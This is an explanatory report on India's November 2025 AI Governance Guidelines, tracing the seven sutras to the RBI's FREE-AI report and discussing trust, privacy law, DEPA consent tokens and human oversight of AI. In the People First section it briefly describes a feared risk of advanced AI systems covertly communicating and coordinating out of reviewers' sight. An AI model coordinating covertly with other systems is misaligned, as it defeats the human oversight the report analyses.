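# The seven sutras of India's AI Governance Guidelines

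## What the Guidelines are and where the seven principles came from

The India AI Governance Guidelines are the Indian government's national policy framework for artificial intelligence. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) issued them on 5 November 2025 under the IndiaAI Mission, a government programme that pays for computing power, datasets and home-grown AI models. They rest on seven principles called sutras, from the Sanskrit word for "thread". The government's Press Information Bureau announced them the same day in *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI Mission* (2025) as a reference for policymakers, researchers and industry. The document is not a statute, and a minister told Parliament that it relies on existing laws and adds no new statutory mechanisms, according to Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow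 unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025).

MeitY (November 2025), in the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, gives each sutra a name and a line of explanation. In paraphrase, they are:

1. Trust is the Foundation: without trust, innovation and adoption will stall.
2. People First: developers should design AI around people, humans should oversee it, and it should empower them.
3. Innovation over Restraint: if all else is equal, responsible innovation takes priority over caution.
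4. Fairness and Equity: AI should promote inclusive development and avoid discrimination.
5. Accountability: it should be clear who is responsible for what, and regulators should enforce the rules.
6. Understandable by Design: AI systems should come with explanations that their intended users and regulators can follow.
7. Safety, Resilience and Sustainability: AI systems should be safe, secure, able to withstand large shocks, and environmentally sustainable.

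Part 1 of the Guidelines restates each principle in a full paragraph, including some qualifications that the short list omits. The full version of People First calls for humans to have final control only "as far as possible", and the full version of Understandable by Design calls for clear explanations only "to the extent technically feasible". Quoting the short list alone makes the principles sound firmer than they are.

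### How a banking report supplied the principles

Work on the Guidelines began in 2023, when the government formed an advisory group on AI under its Principal Scientific Adviser. The Centre for Internet & Society, an Indian research organisation, dates the group's subcommittee on AI governance to 9 November 2023. The subcommittee's draft report came out on 6 January 2025 and contained eight principles, according to *Brifer on MeitYs Report on AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) by USISPF, a US-India business forum. MeitY invited public comment on the draft until 27 February 2025, according to IndiaAI, the government's AI portal. Government bodies, universities, think tanks, industry associations, companies and individuals sent more than 2,500 submissions.

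Meanwhile, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, was working on AI in finance. It set up a committee on 26 December 2024 and published the committee's report on 13 August 2025, according to that day's press release, Reserve Bank of India's *Report of the Committee to develop a Framework...* (2025). The committee, known as FREE-AI ("Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement of Artificial Intelligence"), surveyed banks, other lenders and financial technology firms, interviewed some of their technology chiefs, and reviewed what other countries were doing. The seven sutras first appeared in its report, along with 26 recommendations for the financial sector. The committee chose the word "sutra", which literally means "thread", because the principles were meant to run through the whole life of an AI system, from design to use.

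MeitY had by then formed a second committee of its own. This drafting committee, chaired by Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, began work in July 2025. It reviewed the public comments on the January draft and wrote the final text. It replaced the draft's eight principles with the RBI committee's seven, keeping their names and order. Its brief explanation was that the RBI committee had published "a useful set of principles", which the drafting committee then adapted for use across all sectors. The Guidelines came out only twelve weeks after the FREE-AI report.

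The public comment period closed more than five months before the RBI published the sutras. The 2,500 submissions therefore responded to a draft with a different list of principles, and their number does not measure public support for the seven that replaced it. The comments may well have shaped the recommendations, but the seven principles came from the RBI.

The membership lists go some way towards explaining that route. The RBI committee had eight members, and four of them also sat on MeitY's drafting committee:

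- Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras, a member of the RBI committee and chairman of MeitY's
- Debjani Ghosh, a distinguished fellow at NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, and a former president of the technology industry association NASSCOM
- Abhishek Singh, additional secretary at MeitY and head of the IndiaAI Mission
- Rahul Matthan, a partner at the law firm Trilegal

Ravindran and Ghosh had also served on the subcommittee that wrote the January 2025 draft, so they took part in all three stages. Sharad Sharma, co-founder of the software think tank iSPIRT, worked on the January draft and the final Guidelines but not on the RBI report.

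Four of the people who adopted the sutras had helped to write them as members of the RBI committee, so the agreement between the two documents is weaker evidence than if two independent groups had arrived at the same seven principles. The RBI committee's other four members were its chairman Pushpak Bhattacharyya of IIT Bombay, an executive at HDFC Bank, a security researcher at Microsoft India and an RBI official. The eleven people on MeitY's list include civil servants, academics, policy specialists and a lawyer, but none has a listed post at a sectoral regulator, although MeitY's committee expects those regulators to do most of the enforcing.

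The drafting committee adapted the text for all sectors partly by removing material specific to finance. The RBI committee had introduced trust as the principle of a sector that looks after people's money, and had tied fairness to financial inclusion. The Guidelines apply trust to AI of every kind and make inclusion a goal of national development. Other edits changed the substance of the principles. For example, the RBI committee made the organisations that deploy AI accountable for its results, and the drafting committee added developers.

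### Where the principles should take effect

The Guidelines have four parts. Part 1 contains the sutras. Part 2, by far the longest, discusses the main issues and makes recommendations under six headings called "pillars". Part 3 is an action plan, and Part 4 gives practical guidance in two short lists, one for anyone who develops or deploys AI in India and one for regulators.

The six pillars fall into three pairs:

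| Area | Pillar | Main recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Enablement | Infrastructure | Wider access to data and computing power; AI services on top of public digital systems such as UPI, the national payments network |
| Enablement | Capacity building | Training for citizens, officials, regulators and police |
| Regulation | Policy and regulation | A review of existing laws, with amendments where they leave gaps; common standards; controlled trials of new technology |
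| Regulation | Risk mitigation | An Indian scheme for classifying AI risks; a national database of AI incidents; voluntary measures; human oversight |
| Oversight | Accountability | Liability in proportion to an actor's role, the risk and the care taken; complaint channels; more transparency |
| Oversight | Institutions | A new coordinating group across ministries, expert advice, and resources for the AI Safety Institute |

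The RBI report has the same outline of seven sutras and six pillars, and half of its pillars also concern enabling innovation. The RBI committee named who should carry out its recommendations and set rough deadlines. It assigned a proposed data platform for finance, for instance, to regulators and government in the short term. The Guidelines don't assign their recommendations to specific bodies. Their action plan sorts the recommendations into short, medium and long term without dates, and a separate chart shows the general functions of public bodies. One passage is more specific, stating that MeitY "may publish a schedule" within nine to twelve months for compliance with accountability measures such as transparency reports and self-certification.

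The link between the principles and the pillars is looser still. The committee writes that it used the sutras "as guidance" for its recommendations, but it seldom names the sutra that a given recommendation serves. It does tie human review of AI decisions to People First, and it presents training as a way to build trust, empower people and increase adoption. It also opens the accountability pillar, a set of proposals on enforcement, liability and complaints, by recalling that accountability is also a sutra, which is a single paragraph of principle. Elsewhere readers have to infer the connection, and they could reasonably disagree about it. A fairness audit, for example, could serve Fairness and Equity, Accountability or Trust is the Foundation, and the committee doesn't say which.

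### The explainer of February 2026

The Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026) is easy to mistake for the Guidelines because it has the same title and subtitle. It is an official explainer, published on 15 February 2026, the day before the AI Impact Summit opened in New Delhi. It condenses the Guidelines' four parts into a few pages and updates some facts, such as the number of datasets on AIKosh, the government's data-sharing platform, which rises from 1,500 to more than 9,500. It also sets each group of recommendations beside a list of existing measures, some newer than the Guidelines, such as the 2026 amendments to the IT rules on AI-generated content.

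For five of the seven sutras, the press office copied the full paragraphs from Part 1 word for word, apart from a corrected slip and an added comma under Accountability. It rewrote the other two, People First and Fairness and Equity, without marking the changes. Under People First, it changed the "final control" that humans should have over AI systems to "meaningful control". Under Fairness and Equity, the original rules out discrimination against anyone, "including those from marginalised communities", while the new version has "particularly against marginalised communities". An editor may have only been trying to smooth the prose, and a press office summary is a poor basis for concluding that the policy has changed. Where the two texts differ, the November text is the better guide to what the drafting committee recommended, because the committee wrote it.

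The explainer has also caused confusion about the date. The press office's introduction describes the Guidelines as "releasing in AI Impact Summit 2026", as though they were still to come. Two news agencies covered the explainer that day and gave different accounts. ANI reported in The Tribune's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) that the government had released the Guidelines ahead of the summit, while IANS reported in Free Press Journal's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) that the government would release them at the summit.

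The records leave little doubt that the Guidelines came out in November 2025. The Press Information Bureau announced the launch on 5 November and linked to the full text. The Bureau also reported that on 19 December Jitin Prasada, the minister of state for IT, gave Parliament the same date. A parliamentary committee's report of March 2026 dates the Guidelines to November 2025 as well, according to the summary in PRS Legislative Research's *Impact of Emergence of AI and Related Issues*. The government may have meant to present the Guidelines again to an international audience at the summit, but by then the text was more than three months old.

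### Developers, deployers and the rules they may choose

The Guidelines use a few terms for the actors to whom the sutras assign tasks. A developer builds an AI system, a deployer puts it to use in a product or service, and a user is the person or organisation that uses that product or service. The AI value chain is the sequence of actors and steps that connects them, from data centres and training data through models to finished applications.

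Suppose a company trains a language model, a bank builds a loan adviser on top of it, and a customer asks the adviser for help. The company is the developer, the bank the deployer and the customer the user. Real cases are often less clear. If the bank retrains the model on its own loan records, it has arguably done some of the developing. The committee lists such customisation among the functions in the value chain but does not say which actor it belongs to, and its glossary does not define developer, deployer or user. The committee recognises that the roles need clearer definition. It asks for an update to the Information Technology Act of 2000, India's main law on digital services, to clarify how categories such as "intermediary", which covers everything from telecom companies to cyber cafes, apply to actors in the AI value chain.

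In the example, the bank would answer to the RBI, a sectoral regulator, meaning a body that supervises one industry. Others on the committee's list include the Securities and Exchange Board of India for the stock market and the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) for telecoms. These regulators matter because the committee wants India to govern the uses of AI sector by sector and leave the underlying technology largely alone. The same language model could therefore come under different rules in a bank and a phone company.

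Much of what the committee asks of firms is voluntary. MeitY (November 2025) describes four types of voluntary measure: statements of principle, technical standards, public commitments and audits. One example is a standard from the government's Telecommunication Engineering Centre for rating the fairness of AI systems. To encourage firms to adopt such measures, the committee suggests incentives such as official certification, technical help and access to regulatory sandboxes, where firms can test new products with some protection from legal liability. It expects some of the measures to become mandatory as the industry matures, with sectoral regulators enforcing them.

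## Trust is the Foundation, and why privacy is not a separate principle

In its full wording, the first sutra calls trust "essential to support innovation, adoption, and progress, as well as risk mitigation". MeitY (November 2025) adds that without trust, India will not realise the benefits of AI at scale. The drafting committee then names four things that people need to be able to trust:

- the technology itself
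- the organisations that build AI tools
- the institutions that supervise them
- the individuals who use the tools, whom others must trust to use them responsibly

The committee doesn't say who should do the trusting, and the answer varies. A customer who follows a bank chatbot's advice is trusting the technology and the bank. A woman who never uses AI still has to trust a stranger who could feed her photographs into an image generator.

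The Reserve Bank of India committee was more explicit about this. It wrote that consumers must trust the financial system to be fair and to protect them, while banks and other regulated firms must trust policy to be clear and consistent. One kind of trust can exist without the other, since a bank may be happy with a clear, stable rule that its customers would find too weak.

The RBI committee also put the principle more strongly, calling trust "non-negotiable". Taken literally, this means a bank should not deploy a profitable AI system that would damage public trust. MeitY's committee dropped the phrase, leaving something closer to a prediction that AI will not spread widely unless people trust it. A firm that spread its product widely without earning trust would violate the RBI's rule, but it would only be a counterexample to MeitY's prediction. The contrast is only partial, because the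 RBI committee also described trust as an "enabler" that would speed up adoption.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude, and trustworthiness is the property that earns it. People can trust a chatbot that gives confident but wrong medical advice and distrust a well-tested diagnostic tool. Both committees blur this distinction when they write of "embedding" trust in AI. Engineers can't build people's attitudes into a model, but they can make it more accurate and secure, so that trusting it becomes reasonable.

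The distinction matters because some measures change only the attitude. The Guidelines recommend training programmes and publicity campaigns to "increase societal trust and public awareness about the risks and capabilities of AI". Those two goals can conflict. Someone who learns that language models invent facts ought to trust them less for medical advice. A good campaign would help people tell reliable systems from unreliable ones, which might lower average trust.

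Audits, safety tests and published test results bear more directly on trustworthiness, because they can expose faults that developers then have to fix. The Guidelines leave these mostly voluntary. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, criticised this approach as "trust but verify later" in The Wire's *Green Light for AI, Orange for Rights* in November 2025. It argued that self-regulation in fast-moving, profitable industries often delays or weakens accountability. If that is right, the public has to trust AI systems before anyone has checked whether they are trustworthy.

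### Does adoption stall without trust?

According to the short version of the sutra, innovation and adoption will stagnate without trust. The full version contains the weaker claim that the benefits will not arrive at scale, which could be true even if everyone used AI.

The financial firms in the RBI's surveys named these barriers to wider use of AI: a shortage of skilled people, high costs, poor training data, too little computing power and legal uncertainty. They did not name lack of trust, although legal uncertainty comes close, since the committee counted confidence in policy as a form of trust.

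The RBI's interviews with technology chiefs support the sutra better. In one of the surveys, 67% of 76 firms were exploring at least one use of generative AI, but the interviews showed that most projects were small experiments, such as chatbots for staff. Firms were reluctant to offer customers financial services that relied on generative AI. They worried about sensitive data, bias and outputs they could not explain.

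Yet many firms had adopted other kinds of AI without the checks that would justify trusting them. Of the 127 that reported using AI, 18% kept audit logs, 14% ran regular audits and 14% monitored performance in real time. Doubts about the technology seem to have steered these firms away from riskier uses without stopping adoption. The Finance Ministry was also cautious. The Centre for Internet & Society's comments on the January 2025 draft noted that the ministry had advised officials not to use generative AI tools on official devices, for fear of leaking confidential information.

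All of this concerns the trust of organisations that choose whether to use AI. The RBI surveys did not cover bank customers, so they can't show whether the public would reject AI it distrusted. Often the public has no such choice. A bank can use AI to screen loan applications, and a welfare office can use it to screen claims, whether or not the applicants trust it. The Internet Freedom Foundation warned that people who depend on the state for essential services could become test subjects for high-risk systems. Where people cannot opt out, adoption can continue without their trust, so the sutra's prediction gives deployers little reason to earn it.

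### What this sutra adds to the other six

Much of what would make AI trustworthy appears under other sutras. Fairness and Equity, Understandable by Design, and Safety, Resilience and Sustainability cover the technology, and Accountability covers the organisations that develop and deploy it. Trust is the stated purpose of several of these principles. The full text of Accountability, for instance, begins with the aim that India's AI ecosystem should progress "based on trust".

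The sutra Trust is the Foundation implies that regulators should be competent and independent enough to deserve confidence, and that individual users should not misuse AI tools. No other sutra sets a standard of conduct for either group, and the Accountability paragraph assigns responsibility to developers and deployers.

The Guidelines contain measures that would serve both aims, but the committee links only training to trust, and only in general terms. It recommends training regulators and officials, who it says often lack the technical background to evaluate AI purchases or manage risks. For users, it relies on public education and existing criminal law, which covers impersonation with deepfakes.

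Independence gets much less attention. The Internet Freedom Foundation objected that the proposed governance bodies would all be within MeitY's administrative reach, with no statutory guarantee of independence and no clear power to halt harmful systems, including the government's own. When the January draft proposed a technical secretariat inside MeitY, the Centre for Internet & Society suggested capping the share of industry representatives and fully disclosing experts' affiliations. The Guidelines adopt neither safeguard for the expert committee they propose. Such rules would be an obvious first step toward public trust in the institutions that supervise AI.

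### The privacy principle in the January 2025 draft

The January 2025 draft included a principle of privacy and security. A law firm's summary, *MeitY has issued a Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development* (Rishikaa and Singh, 2025), paraphrases all eight of the draft's principles, and Independent Directors Databank (2025) lists the same eight by name. The Guidelines do not match the old principles to the new ones, so the last column of this table is a judgement based on their wording.

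| Principle in the draft | What it asked for | Closest sutra |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Enough information for users to understand the AI system they are dealing with | Understandable by Design |
| Accountability | Developers and deployers who take responsibility for how their systems work and what they produce | Accountability |
| Safety, reliability and robustness | Systems that withstand errors and misuse, with regular monitoring | Safety, Resilience and Sustainability |
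| Privacy and security | Compliance with data protection law, and protection of users' privacy | Safety, Resilience and Sustainability for security; none for privacy |
| Fairness and non-discrimination | Inclusive systems that do not perpetuate prejudice | Fairness and Equity |
| Human-centred values and "do no harm" | Human oversight, respect for the rule of law and little harm to society | People First, with harm under Safety, Resilience and Sustainability |
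| Inclusive and sustainable innovation | Benefits for everyone and progress on the UN's Sustainable Development Goals | Parts of Innovation over Restraint, Fairness and Equity, and Safety, Resilience and Sustainability |
| Digital-by-design governance | Technology that helps to govern AI and enforce the law | None |

Privacy and digital-by-design governance have no counterpart among the seven sutras. Digital-by-design governance reappears in Part 2 of the Guidelines as the "techno-legal approach", a recommended method of regulation. Privacy also reappears, but in scattered places. The committee asks firms to adopt voluntary privacy measures, and in a passage on digital public infrastructure it even counts privacy among the "key pillars of AI governance".

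Its list of AI risks, however, has no category for privacy. Using personal data without consent to develop an AI system appears there as an example of a "transparency failure". This is an odd place for it, because a company could tell people exactly what it collects and still collect too much.

MeitY's committee gives no reason for leaving privacy out of the principles. The omission probably came from the RBI's list, which has no privacy principle either. The RBI committee still seems to have considered privacy important, since its recommendations call for protecting personal data and the firms it surveyed named data privacy among their major risks. But MeitY's committee could have kept the draft's privacy principle when it adapted the RBI's text.

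As Rishikaa and Singh summarise it, the draft's privacy principle required AI systems to comply with data protection law, which they would have to do anyway, and to maintain users' privacy, which could cover practices that the law permits. The protection lost by dropping the separate principle therefore depends on how much the law leaves uncovered.

The published criticism goes beyond the missing privacy principle, and restoring that principle would not resolve it. The Internet Freedom Foundation objects that the Guidelines treat AI harms as matters of ethics and policy, when they may also violate constitutional rights to equality, free expression and privacy. India's Supreme Court recognised privacy as a fundamental right in 2017. The Foundation wanted the Guidelines to start from such rights, so that an unfair or intrusive system would count as a legal wrong as well as a failure of "responsible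 innovation".

One can also argue that the omission matters little. *India's Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development* (2025), the Internet Governance Project's comments on the draft, acknowledges that it is important to include privacy and security, which protect users' rights. But the group, which studies internet policy, saw little value in general principles without evidence of the problems AI causes in particular settings. On that view, people concerned about privacy should look at the law and how regulators enforce it.

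### What the data protection law covers

The government has not replied directly to critics on this point, but its position is clear enough from the Guidelines, which state that existing laws can deal with many AI risks and that the Digital Personal Data Protection (DPDP) Act of 2023 governs the use of personal data to train models. The official explainer of February 2026 lists the Act and the Data Protection Board, which enforces it, among existing safeguards.

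When the Guidelines came out, the Act was not yet in force. The committee noted that it would take effect only after the government had issued rules to implement it. In January 2025, Tech Policy Press' *India's AI Governance Guidelines Report* had already criticized the government for not yet setting up the Board, and pointed out that the final Act had significantly diluted the Board's powers.

The government issued the Digital Personal Data Protection Rules in mid-November 2025, days after the Guidelines. The provisions on the Board took effect at once. Those on consent managers, the registered intermediaries through which people can give and withdraw consent, were to follow after a year. The part of the Act that matters most for AI training was to start last, after eighteen months, in May 2027. It includes the consent requirements and most of the other duties on organisations that handle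 personal data.

In the meantime, much depends on what organisations do voluntarily. The Centre for Internet & Society surveyed people working on AI in Indian healthcare in early 2024 and found that 77% of healthcare institutions and 64% of technology companies audited or evaluated their data privacy and security measures. These are respectable figures for a period before the Act took effect, but more than a third of the companies did neither, in a field that handles medical records.

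Even when the Act applies in full, it will leave several questions about AI open. The Guidelines list the main ones, and AZB & Partners' *MeitY releases Guidelines on AI Governance* (2025) reads them as a call for greater clarity in the law:

- **Public data.** The Act does not cover personal data that people have themselves made public. How far does that let a developer collect social media posts to train a model?
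- **Purpose.** Data protection law generally requires an organisation to collect data for a stated purpose and use it only for that. A developer of a general-purpose model may not know in advance what people will use it for.
- **Research and "legitimate use".** The Act allows some processing without consent. It is unclear how much AI development could rely on these exceptions.
- **Consent and notices.** A written notice works poorly for a device that continuously records sound and images. The committee raises the possibility of notices that change with the situation, and asks what role consent managers should play.

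The committee's proposals could weaken privacy as well as protect it. It recommends considering amendments to data protection law "to encourage innovation", which could mean wider exceptions for training AI models. It also suggests that India could adopt a right to data portability, which would give people more control over their data by letting them move it between services. A privacy principle would have given regulators a reason to prefer stronger protection. Of the seven sutras, Innovation over Restraint applies most directly to this choice.

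Another gap is that Section 17 of the DPDP Act lets the central government exempt its own agencies on grounds such as national security and public order. The Internet Freedom Foundation worries most about AI in policing, welfare and digital public infrastructure, and the Act may not cover some of the agencies involved. The Foundation also points out that the DPDP Act weakened people's access to official information by amending India's Right to Information Act. That change may make it harder to find out how public bodies use AI.

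### How DEPA would build consent into AI training

An ordinary data protection law forbids a company to use personal data without permission and penalises it if it does. A techno-legal measure builds the requirement into the system, so that the company can't get the data until it has permission. The committee describes this as "digital architecture enforces what law requires". It recommends such measures where there is a clear regulatory aim and many people stand to benefit, and notes that they work best when they have already been tested.

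Its main example is the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA), an Indian system for sharing data with permission. DEPA began in finance, where a loan application shows how it works:

1. A lender asks to see an applicant's bank statements and specifies which records it needs, why, and for how long.
2. The applicant approves the request. The system records the approval as a consent token, a digital permission that computers can check.
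3. The bank's system checks the token and releases only the records that it covers.
4. The system keeps a log, so that an auditor can compare what the lender received with what the applicant approved.

"DEPA for AI Training" would adapt this design for developers. A company that wanted to train a diagnostic model on hospital records would first need permission for that use. It would then get controlled access to the data, for example in a secure computing environment where the model can learn from the records but the company cannot copy them. Training would use privacy-enhancing technologies, which limit how much information about a patient anyone could later extract from the model.

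One such technology is federated learning, in which each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends a central server only the resulting changes, which the server combines. Another is differential privacy, which adds random noise during training so that no single patient's record has much influence on the finished model.

Sinha (2025), in *India's New AI Governance Plan is Much Ado About Nothing*, observes that the Guidelines present DEPA as a possible way out of the trade-off between privacy and innovation. The committee's own account is more cautious. It says the design would make the use of personal data for training more transparent and easier to audit, but concedes that privacy-enhancing technologies can lower a model's performance on some benchmarks. With differential privacy, for example, the noise that hides an individual patient can also hide a pattern that appears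 in only a few patients, such as the early signs of a rare disease. The committee gives no figures for the loss and says policymakers must examine the trade-offs before adopting the approach.

DEPA also depends on the law it enforces. If the DPDP Act lets developers train on public posts without consent, there is no permission for a token to record. The committee advises regulators to encourage techno-legal methods where policies on matters such as privacy are already in place, so the open questions about the Act would have to be settled first.

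Consent is also harder to manage in AI training than in lending. A loan applicant approves one transfer for one purpose, but a model may learn from millions of people's data, and a person who later withdraws consent cannot simply remove their record from it. The Guidelines encourage firms to explore "machine unlearning", which tries to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model, but they do not explain how it would work with consent tokens.

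Critics doubt that technology can do this work fairly. The Centre for Internet & Society warned that a digital-first approach could exclude people without internet access. It cited a blockchain system for land records in Andhra Pradesh that had some success but weakened local institutions and excluded marginalised people. The Internet Freedom Foundation argued that techno-legal tools are "not neutral", because their designers build in assumptions about who has authority and whom the system should be able to trace. Combined with Aadhaar, the national identity system, such tools could deepen surveillance unless enforceable rights limit their use. The Guidelines should answer these objections more fully. The committee cites no independent evaluation of DEPA for AI Training, and one of its references on techno-legal regulation is a set of FAQs from iSPIRT, committee member Sharad Sharma's think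 tank.

The committee also concedes a more basic limit, which is that DEPA has little control over what happens after training. A model trained on hospital records with every patient's consent could still help an insurer guess which of its applicants are likely to fall ill. Those applicants may never have been patients at the hospital, so nobody would have asked for their consent. For such cases, the committee looks to other measures, including bias audits, transparency about how systems reach their results, and sector-specific rules for sensitive uses.

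## People First: how much control humans should keep

The second sutra, People First, is the principle that AI should serve people and remain under their control. Its three official versions differ on how much control people should have:

| | RBI report, August 2025 | Guidelines, November 2025 | Official explainer, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Humans have "final authority" and can override AI | Humans have "final control" | Humans keep "meaningful control" |
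| Qualification | None | "as far as possible" | "wherever possible" |
| Agency and values | AI defers to "human judgment and citizen interest" | AI empowers individuals and reflects the values of the people it serves | AI strengthens "human agency" and reflects "societal values" |
| Disclosure | People know when they are dealing with AI or AI-generated content | Not in this sutra | Not in this sutra |
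| Training | Not in this sutra | "human capacity development" | "capacity building" |

Authority is the right to make a decision, while control is the practical ability to make it. A loan officer may have the authority to overrule an AI credit model, but if she must process 300 applications a day and sees only a score for each, she has little control over who gets a loan. The Reserve Bank of India committee asked for both. It wanted people to be "able to override AI" and made no exceptions. MeitY (November 2025) leaves the power to override out of the sutra and adds the qualifier "as far as possible", so a deployer can argue that human control was not possible for its system. The India AI Governance Guidelines don't specify whether "possible" means technically possible or possible at a reasonable cost.

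The explainer's change from "final" to "meaningful" control could weaken or strengthen the principle. A person with final control makes the final decision, even if she approves everything without reading it. Meaningful control suggests that she must understand what she is approving, but it does not clearly give her the final decision. The explainer also calls for "effective" oversight, a word the November text doesn't use.

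Neither the drafting committee nor the press office explains these edits. The committee may have added "as far as possible" because of cases like high-speed trading, which it discusses later in the Guidelines.

### Oversight, agency and training

The sutra combines human oversight, human agency and training, and a system can provide one without the others. An app that lets a farmer apply for a loan by speaking her own language increases her agency, even if nobody oversees the app. A bank could have an employee approve every AI decision and still give applicants no say.

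None of the three versions specifies which humans should have control. A human reviewer usually works for the deployer, whose interests may differ from those of the person affected. The RBI committee recommended that customers always be able to switch from an AI system to a human representative, which would give them some control. The Guidelines recommend complaint channels but not this option.

It is also unclear whose values AI should reflect. The Guidelines encourage using local datasets to make models "culturally representative", which would serve this part of the sutra, although the committee does not make the connection. If landlords on a rental app wanted to screen out tenants of a particular religion, an app that reflected the landlords' values would violate Fairness and Equity. A developer would have slightly better grounds to refuse under the explainer's phrase "societal values".

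The training the Guidelines recommend would make officials less dependent on vendors' claims when they buy AI systems. Police, cybercrime units and prosecutors would learn to investigate crimes that involve AI. This would do more to protect people from others' use of AI than to give them control over the technology. For ordinary citizens, the committee wants more courses in vocational institutes and smaller cities, besides the awareness campaigns.

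According to the explainer, the government already supports 500 PhD students, 5,000 postgraduates and 8,000 undergraduates in AI. The explainer also lists 570 data labs in smaller cities and a free introductory course, YUVA AI for ALL. Much of this prepares people for jobs in AI. The data labs, for instance, teach annotation, which means labelling the examples a model learns from. This training is useful, but it doesn't necessarily teach people to notice when a fraud detection system is wrong.

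The RBI committee came closer to training people for oversight. It wanted banks and other lenders to train everyone who uses AI, from the board down, and to distinguish expertise in governing AI from general IT skills. Because such experts are scarce, it suggested giving institutions two to three years to bring them in.

### Human review at critical decision points

The committee warns that AI systems can "evolve in ways that are difficult to fully predict", which creates a risk that people will lose control of them. Its main remedy, which it explicitly links to People First, is to keep a human in the loop. At critical decision points, a person should be able to review, override or supplement an AI output before it causes harm. For example, if an AI system flagged a bank account as fraudulent, an employee would look at the evidence before the bank froze the account.

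The Guidelines use "loss of control" for two different problems. One is a system that changes in ways its operators did not predict. The other, described in a passage on future risks, is a group of advanced AI systems that communicate covertly and coordinate in harmful ways. The committee prescribes human review, monitoring and audit trails for both. Review seems much better suited to the first problem, because reviewers can only judge what they can see, and covert coordination would be hidden from them.

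The Guidelines don't define a critical decision point. The RBI committee was more specific, and suggested that firms sort their uses of AI by risk:

- **Low risk:** internal tasks such as summarising documents or sorting email
- **Medium risk:** customer chatbots and fraud detection
- **High risk:** credit decisions, and autonomous systems that make financial decisions or move customers' money

It called for human oversight of autonomous AI in medium-risk and high-risk tasks, and for each firm to define which tasks its AI may perform alone.

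The RBI committee also suggested that people periodically check a sample of AI decisions, perhaps 1%, to find out whether a model has deteriorated unnoticed. These checks take place after the decisions have been made. If a bank's model got 200 of 10,000 decisions wrong, a 1% sample would contain about two of the errors. The bank might learn that it had a problem, but nearly all the affected customers would already have received the wrong decision.

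The Guidelines' glossary defines "human in the loop" much more loosely than the main text does. In the glossary, the term means involving human expertise in the AI lifecycle, "particularly during training and deployment", to improve performance and reliability. A company that hired people to label its training data could claim to meet that definition even if nobody reviewed the finished system's decisions. Regulators who want human review should use the main text's definition.

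### Trading systems that are too fast to supervise

The committee recognises that human review sometimes cannot work, and gives the example of high-speed algorithmic trading, in which computer models select the trades. A system could make thousands of trades in the time a person takes to review one. For such cases the committee suggests circuit breakers, automated checks and limits on what the system can do. For example, a circuit breaker might halt all trading when prices fall by 10%, and a system limit might cap the money a firm's algorithm can put at risk.

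*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three roles for people overseeing AI. A human in the loop approves each decision, a human on the loop monitors the system and intervenes in exceptional cases, and a human over the loop sets objectives and reviews overall performance. Circuit breakers move people from the first role to the other two, which raises the question of whether humans are still in control.

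The same work describes two conditions for human control. The first, "tracking", requires the system's behaviour to respond to human reasons. The second, "tracing", requires that the behaviour can be traced back to a person who understood the system and could influence it. A circuit breaker can meet both. It meets the first if the people who set the 10% threshold wanted to stop panic selling and the breaker stops trading during a panic. It meets the second if they also understood how the algorithms behave and could have changed the threshold, because someone is then responsible for the result.

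An automated limit can also fail both conditions. A threshold that suited last year's market may do nothing about a new kind of failure, and the staff who chose it may have left without recording why. So automated limits are a form of human control only as long as people keep testing and revising them, and decide when trading resumes. The RBI committee's audit recommendations would help, since the committee wanted auditors to confirm that a firm can stop, pause or unwind a malfunctioning AI process.

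Even then, people lose some control, because they can stop the whole system but cannot correct a single bad trade before it happens. "As far as possible" seems a fair description of that compromise in trading, where speed is part of the system's purpose. It is a weak justification for limiting human control where the deployer has simply chosen to be fast. For example, a lender could approve loans in two seconds without human review, but most applicants could wait a day for a person to check a refusal. The Guidelines do not distinguish these cases, but a regulator applying the sutra should.

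### Whether reviewers catch AI errors

Human review helps only if reviewers notice when the AI is wrong. People often rely too heavily on automated outputs and discount evidence against them, a tendency known as automation bias. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this bias persists with new AI tools, and its strength seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

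In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had planted errors in the figures. Participants caught 82% of the errors that resembled typing mistakes, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of the figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the rules for what counted as a valid figure.

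The researchers also offered a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants. It made no meaningful difference, though at £0.75 it may have been too small. Participants who had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected one rejected slightly fewer. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy did not fall. If extra work also discourages rejections in offices, a bank that demands a written justification for every override should expect fewer overrides. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it.

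A smaller experiment more closely resembled supervising an AI agent, a system that carries out a task by itself. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic programming skills completed six tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants were warned in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 79% of the cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the finished code four or five out of five.

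Programming skill helped. Beginners fixed about 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers 57%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants also did better after seeing their results from the first half of the session. A visible failure seemed to make them more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure and only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between, though these numbers are too small to put much weight on.

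Neither experiment included a group that did the same work without AI, so we can't tell how many errors people missed because they deferred to it and how many were just hard to find. The distinction matters less for an oversight policy, because people fail to prevent the harm in both cases.

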